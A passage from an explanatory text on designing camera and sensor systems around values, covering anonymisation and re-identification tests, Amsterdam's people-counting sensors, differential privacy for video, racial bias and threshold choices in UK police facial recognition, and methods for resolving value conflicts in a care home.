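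Results also depend heavily on the test. In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), an attacker with the original surveillance footage identified 9.4% of blurred people at the first attempt, compared with 78.7% in Chen and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that the attacker had to search 5,332 images, whereas Chen and colleagues' test had at most 50 clips, each with its own background and lighting. A supplier's promise of "under 10% re-identification" therefore means little unless the supplier names the test.

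An average can hide a high risk to a few people. *MIRAGE* (2026) studies stick-figure recordings, which show only how a person's joints move. Software could identify the person from about 76% of raw recordings and about 10% of treated ones. But the risk for the most exposed person reached 44% with one identification program, while the median person's risk was 2.2% or less with every program. The same two people were the easiest to identify with most of the programs. Someone with an unusual walk would want the city's 5% limit to apply to each person, not to the average.

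A clip's surroundings can also reveal private information. Chen and colleagues also filmed visitors in a Vienna museum. Even after every visitor was filled in with grey, face-matching software linked 16% of the clips, presumably by the faces in the paintings. In the square, a shop sign and a shadow could reveal where and when someone was standing. General-purpose AI models make such clues easier to use. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), every model tested was better at inferring private attributes from posts with images than the human participants were on average. *MultiPriv* (2025) tests whether models can link scattered images and documents to one individual.

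Most of these figures probably understate the risk, because the attackers used ready-made software. *StablePrivacy* (2026) excludes attackers who train on pairs of original and anonymised video, though a determined attacker would do this. A better requirement for the square would be that software trained on such pairs identifies no individual more than 5% of the time in an agreed test.

Anonymising images protects privacy as secrecy to the extent that attacks on the anonymisation fail. It does nothing for privacy as control, because nobody asks the people in the images for permission. It also does little for contextual integrity. A blurred video of a man sleeping on a bench can still be sent to an advertising firm, and a friend might recognise him by his coat.

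### Sending only numbers

A city that needs only a head count doesn't have to release any pictures. Amsterdam has built two systems that release counts without pictures, and describes them in the Algorithm Register, where Dutch public bodies publish details of their algorithms.

The older system ran from 2019 to 2021. According to the Algorithm Register's *Public Eye* entry, cameras sent encrypted video to a local server, an algorithm counted the people, and the number went to a dashboard for the city's operational staff. The server deleted the video immediately after the count. Near the football stadium, the cameras came on two hours before an event and went off afterwards. The algorithm needed to be about 70% accurate to be useful and reached about 90%, although the city measured the 90% figure on the algorithm's training images, which tends to overstate accuracy.

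An insider could still have learned something from the images, because the city kept about 300 per location to adapt the algorithm to each new place, and a small number of employees could look at them. According to the entry, a leak would do little harm because the cameras hang so high that people are difficult to recognise. But it also lists the cameras at the Marineterrein, a bathing area near the centre, at heights of 3 to 15 metres, and a camera three metres up could show a swimmer's face quite clearly.

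The current system, which started in July 2022, moves the counting into the sensor. According to the Algorithm Register's entry *Slow traffic monitoring system Amsterdam*, each sensor turns images into the number of passers-by in each direction, their speed and density, and whether they are walking or cycling. The city stores no personal data in the system and publishes hourly, daily and weekly totals. In 2024, the website of the Zuidas business district said that the sensors "will not record any images". That is compatible with the register, but a reader could easily conclude that the sensors contain no camera.

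The remaining risk comes from the counts. The city admits that when they are very low, someone with other data could in theory follow one passer-by from sensor to sensor. Suppose the counts between four and five in the morning show one pedestrian outside a bar and one at each of the next four sensors along a canal. A colleague who saw a woman leave the bar alone could work out roughly where she went. The counts would not reveal her route at five in the afternoon, when hundreds of people pass each sensor.

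Whoever maintains a sensor can also change what it sends. A tester can confirm that only counts leave the device, but the result holds only for the software running that day, and the next update could make the same device send pictures. The city would need to repeat the test after every update and limit who can install updates. Someone could also tamper with the device on site. The Hague has a similar counter, in which a server beside the camera counts the people in a few seconds of video and then deletes the video. The Algorithm Register's *Pressure measurement* entry lists physical hacking as a risk for this system.

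A radar sensor avoids part of this problem. openresearch.amsterdam's *Relaunch mmWave sensor* describes a device that detects moving people as collections of dots. The hardware imposes this limit, so a software update cannot remove it. But people can be identified from moving stick figures, so someone should check whether they can also be identified from moving dots.

Doing the counting on the sensor protects secrecy better than blurring does, because it leaves no video for an outsider to attack. It also fits contextual integrity while the counts go to traffic managers, but the fit is less obvious once the city publishes them. It gives people no control unless the designer adds some. For example, Hackett (2021) reports in *Following the crowd* that swimmers at the Marineterrein could press a button if they did not want the camera to film them.

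### Adding noise to the answer

The university may want statistics that the city's counter cannot provide, such as how many people cross the square from south to north. Differential privacy is a way to release such statistics while limiting what they reveal about any one person.

A system that answers questions about a day's video is differentially private if it would give any particular answer with almost the same probability whether or not a particular woman came to the square that day. It achieves this by adding random noise to the true answer. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be, since their ratio can be at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the ratio is at most about 2.7, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she had been there could become at most 73% sure after seeing the answer.

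Applying this to video is difficult because a designer has to know how much one person can change the answer. An early system, *VideoDP* (2019), ran its queries on a randomly generated private version of the footage. *Privid* (2021) takes a simpler approach, based on how long people stay in view. The camera's owner chooses a number of seconds, ρ (rho), and a number of appearances, K. The system then guarantees ε-differential privacy for anything visible at most K times, for at most ρ seconds each time. This guarantee does not depend on finding the woman in the video, whereas blurring fails whenever the software overlooks a face. It also covers her rucksack and her gait, because they are visible only as long as she is.

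The system cuts the video into short chunks and runs the university's own program on each chunk separately. For each chunk, the program returns up to a fixed number of rows, for instance one row for each person who enters. The system counts the rows, adds noise and releases only the noisy total. Suppose the city sets ρ = 30 seconds and K = 1, and the university asks for 10-second chunks, at most five rows per chunk and ε = 1. The noise follows in four steps:

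1. A visit of 30 seconds usually touches three or four chunks. The worst case begins in the last frame of one chunk and runs on into three more, so the formula is 1 + ⌈ρ ÷ chunk length⌉ = 1 + ⌈30 ÷ 10⌉ = 4 chunks. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
2. Her presence could change every row that the program returns for those chunks. That makes 5 rows × 1 appearance × 4 chunks = 20 rows.
3. Each row adds one to the count, so she can change the count by at most 20. This figure is called the sensitivity.
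4. The system draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of sensitivity ÷ ε = 20 ÷ 1 = 20.

The released count will be off by 20 on average, and by more than 60 about one time in twenty. That is harmless if 12,000 people cross the square in a day, but it makes a count of 15 people at night worthless.

The figure is 20, although an honest analyst's program would list the woman only once, because *Privid* is designed for analysts whom the owner does not trust. A dishonest analyst could write a program that returns five rows for every chunk that contains a red hat and none for the others, which would turn a head count into a search for one person. The noise has to be large enough to hide her in that case too.

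The guarantee weakens for someone who stays longer. The table applies the same formula, with the noise left at 20, and assumes the worst case, in which an analyst's program is looking for exactly that person.

| Time in view | Chunks | Rows | Effective ε | A 50% suspicion could rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4 | 20 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 minute | 7 | 35 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 31 | 155 | 7.75 | over 99.9% |
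| 30 seconds, twice a day for a week | 56 | 280 | 14 | over 99.9% |
| 8 hours | 2,881 | 14,405 | 720 | practical certainty |

The commuter in the fourth row is better protected than she appears. An analyst could establish that she was in the square at some time that week, but each single crossing is still protected at ε = 1. The man who sells ice cream there all day and a homeless person who sleeps on a bench have almost no protection. Raising ρ to eight hours would protect them both, but the noise would have a scale of 14,405, making the count useless.

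*Privid* offers two solutions. If everyone already knows that the ice cream seller works there, the owner can decide not to hide it. The owner can also mask the places where people linger, such as the stall and the bench, so that people are visible to the program only as they come and go. In three test videos, masks shortened the longest time in view by a factor of 1.7 to 9.7. But with the bench masked, the university can no longer study the people on it.

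The owner also has to estimate ρ. In one street scene, detection software missed 76% of the people but estimated the longest stay at 354 seconds. The true figure was 270, so the error was in the safe direction. But this check used ten-minute segments, which are too short to show that someone sits in one place all day. The city would need to observe the square for several days before making any privacy guarantee.

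Repeated queries weaken the protection, so every frame of video has a budget. If the city sets the budget at ε = 1 and the university's query uses all of it, nobody can query that day's video again. To allow ten such queries, the city would have to limit each to ε = 0.1, and the noise would rise to 200. Even so, the system can still answer many useful questions. Across its test queries, *Privid* was 79% to 99% as accurate as the same analysis without protection. The lowest figure came from counting people who walked in one direction over 12 hours.

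The method cannot help find the lost child at the fair, because that search has to single out one person. It also does not protect people from the city, which keeps the full video and which the analysts have to trust. But the city can add noise to its counts without keeping any video. In the Amsterdam example, the woman's walk home adds one to each of five hourly counts. Adding noise with a scale of 5 to every published count would guarantee ε = 1 for the whole walk. The noise would hide her at four in the morning and hardly affect the totals at five in the afternoon.

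Differential privacy serves secrecy in a precise sense, by limiting what anyone can infer about one person's presence. It does not determine whether the university is a suitable recipient, so the city remains responsible for contextual integrity. The people in the square have no control over ρ or ε.

### A square where nobody is identifiable

Suppose the city combines the strongest of these methods. A sealed box on a pole counts people with a sensor that cannot form a picture, adds noise to the count and sends out one number an hour. Assume that no attacker, inside or outside the city, could learn anything about anyone from it. The box still looks like a camera, so within a month a couple who used to kiss by the fountain have stopped, and a man who made speeches from the steps every Saturday has gone elsewhere.

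The box passes every privacy test, as does the fall detector in the case of the resident who started undressing in the bathroom. If the city replaced the box with an empty one, the couple would behave the same way, so the cause cannot be anything the system does with information.

One response is that the couple have lost something other than privacy, perhaps freedom, and that the city should list it as a separate value. This keeps "privacy" precise enough to test. Another response, closer to how the couple would describe their loss, is that privacy includes having places where one does not feel observed, as the complaints about Google Glass suggested. The choice matters less to an engineer than it seems, because either way the specification lacks a requirement about what people do in the square. The city could count how many people sit on the steps on ten Saturdays before the installation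 and ten after. This measure would be crude, but it could show a loss that no test of the box would find.

The city might reply that the couple are mistaken and that a sign would fix it. Amsterdam's counting cameras could be mistaken for surveillance cameras, as AMS Institute's *First findings* notes, although no human watches the images. The Algorithm Register's *Print image (NL)* entry, on a former city app that showed how busy places were, lists residents' feeling of being watched as a risk. Part of the city's answer was that the data were only aggregate counts. That is a good reply to someone who fears being identified, but only if they believe it, and they cannot check it by looking at the camera.

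The speaker on the steps may be right. If the hourly count jumps whenever he draws a crowd, the city can send officers to break it up without knowing who anyone is. Differential privacy is designed to preserve such facts about groups, because the count is meant to measure them. A rule about who may see the count, and for what purpose, might reassure him, but a sign would not. The couple would probably be more reassured by a shutter they can close and see closing than by a proof about ε.

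## Equal treatment as error rates and thresholds

A face-matching system can pass every privacy test and still stop the wrong people far more often in one group than another. Testers check for this by measuring the rates of false matches (false alerts) and missed matches separately for each group. Both rates change with the decision threshold, and the false match rate also depends on whose photographs are on the watchlist.

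### From the equality duty to a measurement

Britain provides an unusually clear example of a law being translated into such a measurement. Under the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty concerns how an authority makes its decisions and specifies no error rates.

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police after the force scanned his face twice, once at a protest. A lower court dismissed his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). It held that the force had not done enough to make sure the software was free of racial or gender bias. The Law Gazette reported that this breach of duty began before the force first scanned him in December 2017 and was still going on. In *Bridges v South Wales Police*, a lawyer's presentation on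 the case, Goulding (2021) notes that the force had no proper tests and no access to the manufacturer's information. The force could not use that lack of evidence as an excuse, because its duty required it to seek the evidence.

The court objected that the force had never found out whether the software was biased. It did not rule that the software was biased. In the terms of the values hierarchy, the court supplied a norm, "find out whether the software misidentifies some groups more often". Others still had to turn that norm into a requirement by choosing the groups, the number of people to test and how large a gap between groups would count as a failure.

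### The recommended threshold

Mansfield (2023) made those choices for the National Physical Laboratory in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The study tested NEC software that both the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. The laboratory recorded the recruits walking, and reused those recordings in its 2026 test. For the 2023 study, it compared the recruits' faces with about 178,000 custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. This list was more than ten times as long as any a police force had used, because on a realistic list the software would have made too few mistakes to compare between groups.

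The table shows how many recruits the software falsely matched at least once. White recruits made 45% of the walks, Black recruits 29% and Asian recruits 26%.

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White | Detection rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 82% |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 85% |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 88% |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 | 94% |

At a threshold of 0.64, the groups have equal false match rates because there are no false matches in any group. At 0.56, the rates differ by much more than chance would explain. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where operationally possible, which is the closest thing the Bridges judgment has to a technical specification.

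The laboratory called a system equitable if it met any one of three criteria: the groups' results did not differ, the difference was not statistically significant, or the difference was inconsequential in real use. The second criterion is weak because a smaller test makes any system more likely to pass. At a threshold of 0.60, the laboratory found no significant imbalance in false matches. But six people picked at random from the walks would include no White person only about 3% of the time, so a different statistical test of the same six people might have found a significant one. With slightly looser face detection settings at the same threshold, the software detected 83% of Black women and 90% of everyone else. A buyer who read only the word "equitable" would not know that the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 0.051, just above the 0.05 cut-off for significance.

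The third criterion is more useful. With a watchlist of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.60, the system gives about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by, so even a large ratio between groups' false alert rates would affect few people on any one day.

Some unequal results did not depend on the threshold. On the most crowded day, the software detected 91% of the recruits taller than 170 cm and 77% of the shorter ones, probably because taller people were standing in front of them. This gap may be the most important result in the study for a fair that wants to find lost five-year-olds. The remedy is to move the camera or thin out the crowd.

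### Whose photographs are on the list

Mansfield also estimated the false match rates for two realistic watchlists. One had 10,000 images in proportion to arrests in London, and the other had 1,000 in proportion to arrests in South Wales. At a threshold of 0.56 the estimates were:

| Person not on the list | London list | South Wales list |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 1 in 920 | under 1 in 100,000 |
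| Black man | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 84,000 |
| Asian woman | under 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 86,000 |
| Asian man | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| White woman | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| White man | 1 in 5,800 | 1 in 32,000 |

Black women have the highest rate of false matches with the London watchlist, while White men have the highest with the South Wales watchlist, even though the software, threshold and faces are the same. The software mostly confuses people with others of their own group, so each extra photograph of a White man slightly increases the risk of a false match for other White men. The South Wales estimates rest on very few high scores, so the exact order of the groups may be wrong, but the mechanism is not in doubt. A requirement such as "equal false match rates" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the watchlist. Mansfield suggests that forces could run the recruits'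 photographs against a specific watchlist before using it, and a specification could require this test.

### What a higher threshold costs

If a high threshold makes false matches equal by making them rare, a designer might ask why anyone would choose a low one. Suppose 20,000 people from one group walk past a camera. Raising the threshold cuts false matches among them from 20 to 2 and detection from 90% to 70%. Eighteen people are spared a wrongful stop. How many people the system no longer finds depends on how many of the group were on the list:

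| People on the list who walk past | Found at the lower threshold | Found at the higher threshold | No longer found | Spared a false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 18 |
| 90 | 81 | 63 | 18 | 18 |
| 200 | 180 | 140 | 40 | 18 |

Whether the higher threshold protects the group depends partly on who is on the list. If the list contains missing children, the threshold harms those who are no longer found. If it contains suspects, those no longer found benefit, but anyone they go on to hurt is worse off and may well belong to the same group as the eighteen.

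Using a separate threshold for each racial group would require the system to infer each passer-by's race and apply a different standard because of it. Some of those inferences would be wrong, and in Britain the practice would probably be direct discrimination. Better software is a more promising way to reduce differences in error rates.

### The police national database

British police faced this trade-off in a system little known outside the service. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a still image, such as one from a security camera, and software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, reports tests of the database's software, made by Cognitec, on the recruits' photographs. The table gives the results as percentages, and a false match means that the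 software returned someone although the person in the image was not in the database.

| Threshold | False match: White | Asian | Black | Detection: White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.3 | 97.9 | 86.9 |
| 0.85 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 96.9 | 99.2 | 96.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 99.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 0.70 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 |

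A threshold of 0.85 comes closest to making both false match rates and detection equal. At 0.90, only the false match rates are equal, and at 0.80, detection is nearly equal but the false match rates are far apart.

Whether lowering the threshold increases or reduces the disparity between groups depends on whether the disparity is measured as a difference or a ratio. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate is 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. At 0.70, the rates are 71.6% and 14.9%. The ratio falls from about 100 to about 5, while the difference grows from 10 percentage points to 57. A requirement that the rate for Black women be at most five times the rate for White women would therefore rule out 0.80 but allow 0.70, even though almost three quarters of searches for Black women who are not in the database would then return someone else.

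A false match in a retrospective search harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the image. Who is harmed depends partly on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated the effect at a threshold of 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests. Asian men, about 7% of those arrested, would make up 27% of the people wrongly placed at the top of the results. White men, 69% of those arrested, would make up 29%. The estimate used a test database with equal numbers from each group, and the real database has a different mix.

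*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, then reversed the change a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%, according to council documents the journalists saw. The laboratory's report does not include these percentages because it measured accuracy on test images and did not count leads.

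The fall sounds like a heavy price for fairness, but a potential match is not the same thing as a correct one. Here are two invented sets of 1,000 searches that both fit the council's figures:

| Images submitted | Searches where the person is in the database | Lower threshold: right, wrong | Higher threshold: right, wrong | Right matches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As clear as the laboratory's | 152 | 152, 408 | 140, 0 | 12 |
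| Mostly poor | 400 | 380, 180 | 140, 0 | 240 |

In the first case the police lost almost nothing but false leads, while in the second they lost most of the people they could have identified. Only a record of what happened to each lead could show which case is closer to the truth. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 57 positive matches or leads from Police Scotland's 3,813 searches of the database, or 1.5%, which points towards the first. But real security camera images are often much worse than the laboratory's, which points towards the second.

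The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests gives a detection rate of over 99% at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, detection reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below, where the false match rate for Black women is about 10% or more. The *Summary* describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances" and presents trained staff as the safeguard against errors.

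The laboratory did not test those staff, but the police inspectorate reported on them in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence, and officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Wilding and Boffey note that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake.

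Replacement software may largely resolve the dilemma. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a separate test, an algorithm made by Idemia has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that police forces can start using it in 2027. The government also plans a law requiring independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using a system. This would put into statute roughly what the Court of Appeal had interpreted "due regard" to require.

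With live cameras, the inequality has shifted from false identifications to correct ones. Essex Police paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a statement by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. According to Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026), two studies then found no sign that the force's software falsely identified any group excessively, but they did find disparities in correct identification. This gap is easy to overlook because it doesn't cause innocent people to be stopped, but it means that wanted people in one group are more likely to escape arrest than wanted people in another.

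### Other ways to measure the gap

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru brought the subject to wide attention in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three commercial gender classification programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Classifying gender is a different task from matching faces, so these figures do not apply to a watchlist.

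The study prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to look for similar gaps in face matching, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In 2019 NIST reported that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. But the best programs did much better. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, notes in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that NIST could detect no difference in false positives between groups for identification software from six suppliers.

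In March 2025, even the best-performing system still wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50, according to Federation of American Scientists research cited by CaraComp. Such a ratio should be reported with the two rates behind it. They could be one false match in 10,000 and one in 3.58 million, a difference that would matter a great deal in a search of 19 million photographs but hardly at all when a phone checks its owner's face.

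ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard from 2024, explains how to estimate and report differences in error rates between groups, which helps laboratories produce comparable figures. It does not set a limit on those differences, so a client who wants one has to specify it.

FHIBE is a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Alice Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI published it in *Nature* in 2025 so that developers could check vision tasks for bias, including face matching, finding people in a picture and estimating their pose. The people photographed described their own ancestry, age and pronouns, so testers don't have to guess anyone's group from a photograph. The set averages about 24 people per country or territory, too few to estimate false match rates reliably for any one of them.

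### Whether equal error rates make a system fair

The case for treating equal rates as the requirement is simple, and most of the tests above take something like it for granted:

1. Innocent people have an equal claim not to bear the cost of a system's mistakes.
2. A false match costs an innocent person much the same, whichever group that person belongs to.
3. A group's false match rate shows how likely its innocent members are to bear that cost.
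4. So a fair system has the same false match rate for every group.

Few people would reject the first premise, but there are several ways to honour an equal claim. Suppose one supplier's system falsely matches 10 in every 10,000 people in both of a town's two groups. A rival's falsely matches 1 in 10,000 in the first group and 5 in 10,000 in the second. Different conceptions of justice pick out different metrics, and then different suppliers:

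| Conception of justice | What to measure | Which supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Equality: nobody's risk exceeds anyone else's | The gap between groups | The first |
| Priority: the worst-off matter most | The highest group rate | The rival |
| Sufficiency: everyone is safe enough, say under 3 in 10,000 | Each group's rate against a ceiling | Neither |
| Utility: less harm in total | All false matches added together | The rival |

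The first supplier's system would cause more wrongful stops in both groups, which is hard to defend to the people stopped. Under the rival's system, the second group faces five times the first group's risk, and if the second group already has reason to think the police suspect it, that disparity may itself do harm. A sensible specification would probably cap the rate of wrongful stops for every group and also limit the gap between groups.

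False matches often affect people differently. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, spent 30 minutes proving who he was after a facial recognition camera wrongly matched him. For another person, an officer might glance at the two pictures and dismiss the match. If officers dismiss false matches more readily for some groups than for others, equal false match rates will produce unequal treatment.

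The third premise wrongly treats a group's average error rate as each member's risk. At a threshold of 0.80, the database software had a 5.5% false match rate for Black people, but the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. In Mansfield's study, one recruit's photographs closely matched five different strangers, and the laboratory could not work out why. Comparing groups would not address that recruit's grounds for complaint, or help the 24 recruits of mixed or other ethnicity, whom the study did not analyse as a group.

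People also reasonably want alerts to be equally reliable for each group, but equal error rates rule this out when a larger share of one group is on the watchlist. Suppose 20,000 people from each of two groups pass a camera, and the system detects 90% of the people on the watchlist and falsely matches 0.1% of the others in both groups. Ten people in the first group are on the watchlist and 40 in the second. About 31% of the alerts for the first group will be right, and about 64% for the second. An officer who trusts every alert equally will be wrong much more often about alerts for the first group. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved results of this kind in 2016 for software that scores people's risk of reoffending. When groups differ in this way, no imperfect system can equalise every measure at once, so whoever writes the requirement has to choose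 which to equalise.

### Fair software in unfair use

A matcher with equal error rates can still burden one group more than another. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 6,000 for everybody, and the camera is outside a station in a mostly Black district. If residents pass it 500 times a year and people from elsewhere pass it ten times, each year it will produce about 83 false alerts per 1,000 residents and fewer than two per 1,000 outsiders. A requirement on where cameras may go, or on false alerts per resident, would address this disparity, which testing the software would not reveal.

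Dadge, in *Facial recognition policing*, argues that accuracy is only one of many issues in police use of the technology. Big Brother Watch (2023), a campaign group that opposes all live facial recognition, objected to the idea that police could use settings to deal with bias. A fair reply at the time was Mansfield's statement to MPs that bias appeared at low thresholds, which he believed the police did not use, as Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported. He was talking about live cameras. The reversal on the national database the following year strengthens the campaigners' objection, because it shows how quickly an organisation can undo a fair setting that gets in its way.

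Error rates also don't measure how people are treated when the system makes a mistake. Being taken for a criminal in front of one's children is humiliating even if it happens equally often in every group. Philosophers call this a question of recognition, meaning whether an institution treats people as equals or as suspects.

A separate complaint concerns procedure. The data protection regulator learned of the database's bias only a week before it commented in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called the delay disappointing. Even if the lower threshold was the right choice, the police forces that wanted more leads chose it, and the people who might become suspects had no say. A specification could prevent a repeat by requiring anyone who wants to lower the threshold to publish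 each group's error rates at the new value first.

### Consent to the test

Testing whether a face recognition system treats groups equally requires many photographs of faces. The 401 recruits whose photographs the National Physical Laboratory used in 2025 had given informed consent to further tests of face recognition for policing. The other 180,000 or so images were custody photographs of about 116,000 people whom the police had arrested, some as young as 12. The laboratory does not describe any consent from them to the use of their photographs in improving a system for finding suspects. To balance the groups, about a third of the custody photographs had to show Black people, who make up 4% of the population of England and Wales.

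The police could answer that they already held the photographs and that the test exists to protect the groups in it. That is a reasonable defence of one test, but it is weakened by the inspectors' finding that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted. FHIBE's makers instead paid the people in it, asked for their consent and let them withdraw later. But FHIBE would fill less than 6% of the laboratory's reference list. With so few faces, false matches might be too rare to compare between groups, and a biased system could pass as equitable. Until someone pays for a much larger set of volunteers, a client who insists on consent will have to accept a less sensitive test.

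## When values conflict

The choice between volunteers and custody photographs for a bias test is a conflict between the values of consent and equal treatment. A conscientious person working alone would still face it. Van de Poel distinguishes such conflicts from disagreements between stakeholders about values.

The care home has a conflict between values in its bathrooms. For the sake of dignity its cameras show nothing of them, but a fall on tiles is more dangerous than a fall on carpet. People at the home could also disagree about a bathroom camera, in any of four ways:

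- Relevance: the supplier thinks dignity is not at stake if only software processes the pictures, and the residents think it is.
- Importance: a resident and her daughter both care about safety and dignity, but the daughter puts safety first.
- Conception: the manager takes privacy to mean secrecy and wants no camera, while a resident takes it to mean control and wants to decide for herself.
- Specification: two carers agree that nobody may watch a resident wash, but only one of them thinks that a moving stick figure on a phone would break that rule.

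Showing both carers the phone might settle their dispute. It would not help the mother and daughter, who understand each other perfectly well.

### Four ways to resolve a conflict between values

Suppose 20 falls a year happen in the bathrooms. The home is considering three options, and its staff have scored each from 0 to 10 for safety and for dignity:

| Option | Falls found within five minutes | What a carer sees after an alert | Safety | Dignity |
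|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camera | 4 | Nothing | 2 | 10 |
| Camera that shows a stick figure | 16 | A stick figure | 8 | 6 |
| Ordinary camera | 18 | The resident, perhaps undressed | 9 | 1 |

The home could compare the options on a common scale by giving each value a weight, multiplying each score by the weight for that value, and adding up the results. This is a simple form of multiple criteria analysis. With equal weights, the totals are 6 for no camera, 7 for the stick figure and 5 for the ordinary camera. The stick figure stays ahead as long as dignity has between 17% and 60% of the weight. Above that range, having no camera is best, and below it, the ordinary camera is best. Cost-benefit analysis uses money as the common scale, which requires someone to put a price on being seen naked.

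Another strategy, called satisficing, is to set a minimum for each value and accept any option that meets them all. If the system must find at least 12 of the 20 falls and no carer may see a resident undressed, only the stick figure passes. The home doesn't have to decide how many falls a resident's dignity is worth. But the result depends heavily on the minimums. If the home required the system to find 17 falls, no option would pass, and if it required only four, two would pass and the minimums would give no reason to prefer either.

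Respecification means looking for another reading of a norm or requirement that still serves the value adequately. The home had assumed that safety required detecting falls. The home could instead require a carer to check on any resident who has been in the bathroom for 20 minutes. The bedroom camera already covers the bathroom door, so the bathroom needs no sensor. Help would arrive later than with a bathroom camera, and the home has to judge whether 20 minutes is soon enough. A bad respecification removes the conflict by making the value meaningless, for instance by deciding that dignity permits any picture that fewer than three people see.

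The remaining strategy is innovation. A ceiling radar that forms no picture of the resident might detect as many falls as the camera. If it worked, the home would no longer have to choose between safety and privacy. But somebody has to develop and test it, and residents will still be at risk of falling in the meantime.

### When people disagree

Value dams and value flows are strategies for handling disagreements among people. A value dam rules out any feature that even a few stakeholders strongly oppose, while a value flow is a feature that most stakeholders want and that designers should usually include. The home could list possible features and ask all 40 residents about each. If six of them strongly opposed any lens in the bathroom and 35 wanted an alarm cord they could reach from the floor, the home would leave out the lens and fit the cord, although the cord would not help a resident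 who was unconscious.

Negotiation is more flexible. The manager might offer to put cameras only in the bathrooms of residents who have fallen before, and the families might accept in return for lower fees. Those residents would then bear the whole burden, and they may be the least able to attend the meeting. The reversal of the threshold on the police national database had the same weakness, because nobody spoke for the people who might become suspects.

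Van de Poel also suggests deliberation that aims at what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on what to do while still disagreeing, to some extent, about why. The daughter could support the 20-minute check because it makes her mother safer, and the mother could support it because it keeps cameras out of the bathroom. They would not have to agree on whether safety matters more than dignity. Such an agreement lasts only as long as people's reasons for it. For example, a manager who supports the check because it is cheap may drop it when cameras get cheaper.

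### Whether values share a scale

The staff's scores for dignity were guesses. If the stick figure deserved 3 instead of 6, it would come out ahead only when dignity had between 33% and 46% of the weight. Critics of weighing doubt that better scores exist. They think that many values are incommensurable, meaning that no single unit measures both. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To add up safety and dignity, the home needs an exchange rate, such as how many falls found make up for one resident seen undressed.
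2. Nothing about falls or dignity fixes that rate.
3. So whoever sets the weights decides the outcome, and the calculation only makes the decision look like a measurement.

Boot argues in *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values* that incommensurability sometimes prevents a "principled compromise", a rational way of trading values off, for instance by assigning them weights. By contrast, SURVEILLE (2015), a policy brief on surveillance technologies, claims that its method for judging these technologies case by case can reconcile security and privacy "in a rational and structured way".

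Defenders of weighing can reply that people often compare such things without a common unit. Showing a carer a stick figure is clearly better than leaving a woman on the tiles until morning, and saving ten seconds clearly doesn't justify filming 40 people naked. These judgements limit the range of plausible exchange rates, and if one option comes out best at every rate in that range, the calculation is useful even without an exact rate. They can add that the home has to choose anyway. If it prefers no camera to the stick figure, it accepts that carers will find 12 fewer falls a year within five minutes, and it is more honest to write that down.

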